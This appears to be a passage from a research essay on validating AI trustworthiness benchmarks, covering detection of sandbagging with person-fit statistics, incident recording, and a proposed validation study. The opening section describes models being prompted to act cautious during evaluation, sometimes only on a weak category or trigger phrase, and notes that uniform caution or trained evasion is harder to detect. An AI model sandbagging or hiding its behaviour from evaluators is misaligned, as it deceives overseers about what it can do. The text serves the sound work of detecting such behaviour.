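Some models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour, which evaluators call sandbagging when the model hides what it would normally do. The statistics used to estimate a model's ability can also help detect this change. If a model refuses requests that most models fail to refuse but complies with ones that nearly all refuse, its pattern of answers is improbable even if its total score looks normal. Psychologists use measures of this kind, called person-fit statistics, to find exam candidates who may have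 cheated or answered carelessly.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on HarmBench's direct requests. They used a hidden prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every request, and in others only to the model's weakest category or to requests containing a trigger phrase. They set the alarm to flag 10% of ordinary models.

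| Check | Selective caution | Caution on every request |
|---|---|---|
| Person-fit | 80–100% caught, depending on the prompt's wording | 35% caught |
| Person-fit and comparison with the model's earlier score | 94–97% caught across all types of run | 94–97% caught across all types of run |

A model that acts cautious on every question produces the same pattern of answers as one that really is cautious, so person-fit statistics often miss it. Comparing a model's score with an earlier one requires an earlier score that can be trusted, which a new model won't have. The experiments also tested only models that were following a prompt. They didn't test models trained to evade detection, which might vary their answers in ways that are harder to detect.

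A flag is only a reason to look further. If 5% of models sandbag selectively, and the check catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest, then among 1,000 models it will flag 45 that sandbag and 95 that don't.

Auditors can't apply person-fit directly to a trustworthiness total because it requires an expected pattern of answers for a given ability, and a formative composite has none. For example, it isn't suspicious for an assistant to rarely hallucinate but give in to hostile messages. They would have to run the check within each component, and a model that hid its behaviour in only one of them could still raise its total.

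### No agreed record of failures

Predictive evidence requires a record of what went wrong when people used the system. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that benchmark success is often a weak proxy for the outcomes people want, partly because averages can hide failures among particular groups, such as novice users. But companies have no agreed way of recording those outcomes. One hospital may log every wrong dose that a nurse notices, while another logs only those that reach a patient.

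Counts of incidents also depend on how many people use a system. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from chatbots' inadequate responses to American teenagers who had attempted suicide. Their estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times their estimate for Claude Sonnet 5, although both responded inadequately 12.5% of the time. The difference comes mainly from their assumption that ChatGPT has 59% of the relevant users and Claude 3%. These estimates are illustrative and don't count observed injuries, but differences in usage would distort real incident reports in the same way. A validation study would have to divide incidents by the number of times people used each system, and companies rarely publish that number by type of request.

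Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST could collect feedback on how organisations use benchmarks. The same body could define reportable failures and collect the usage figures.

### A study that could decide

A convincing study would follow the multitrait-multimethod design and test every system on each component in at least three formats. For a hospital assistant, the formats could be choosing from a list, writing a free answer, and filling in a practice order form that software checks. In each format, the researchers would ask ordinary questions with accurate leaflets, repeat them with a false dose in a leaflet, and then send hostile messages. The hostile messages should try to get something other than a false dose, such as an order the user has no authority to place, so that one failure doesn't count under two components.

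Doctored leaflets don't test vulnerability to poisoned training data. For open-weight models, the researchers could also fine-tune copies on a fixed number of altered examples and measure the change.

The researchers would measure general capability separately, with at least two tests that share no questions or formats with the other nine. They would also choose many model families rather than many models from each family. By the earlier formula, 60 models from 30 families, two from each, are worth about 38 independent models. That is more than twice as many as 60 models from 12 families, five from each. Shorter tests could make this practical. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen according to the model's previous answers, could closely reproduce scores on several full refusal benchmarks. A short test would share any faults of the full version, so the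 researchers would need to validate the full version first.

Before any system went into use, the researchers would publish their weights, their definition of an incident and their predictions. Hospitals would then record incidents per 10,000 requests for a year, and investigators who didn't know the test scores would classify the incidents. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tests how well commonsense benchmarks predict usefulness in other tasks, and its standard is suitable here. A score should relate to relevant outcomes and add information beyond general capability.

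| Result for families left out of the analysis | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Capability alone predicts incidents as well as anything else | The trustworthiness tests add nothing useful for this purpose |
| One factor fits all nine tests after allowing for format, and improves on capability | Good evidence for a shared construct |
| Three factors fit better, and predict better than one | The components are separate properties that matter separately |
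| The published total predicts as well as three separate scores | The total is an adequate summary for these hospitals, whether or not it reflects one construct |

The study would need many incidents as well as many systems. Four incidents recorded in one year are compatible with a long-run average of about 1 to 10 a year, while 100 are compatible with roughly 80 to 120, which is a proportionally narrower range. Serious failures are rare, so the researchers would probably have to count near misses, such as wrong doses that a pharmacist caught.

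Hospitals would also refuse, rightly, to use assistants that did badly in the tests. That would leave only good scorers in the sample and weaken any correlation between scores and incidents. The hospitals could assign the assistants that passed a minimum standard to wards at random, so that the most careful wards didn't all end up with the same one.
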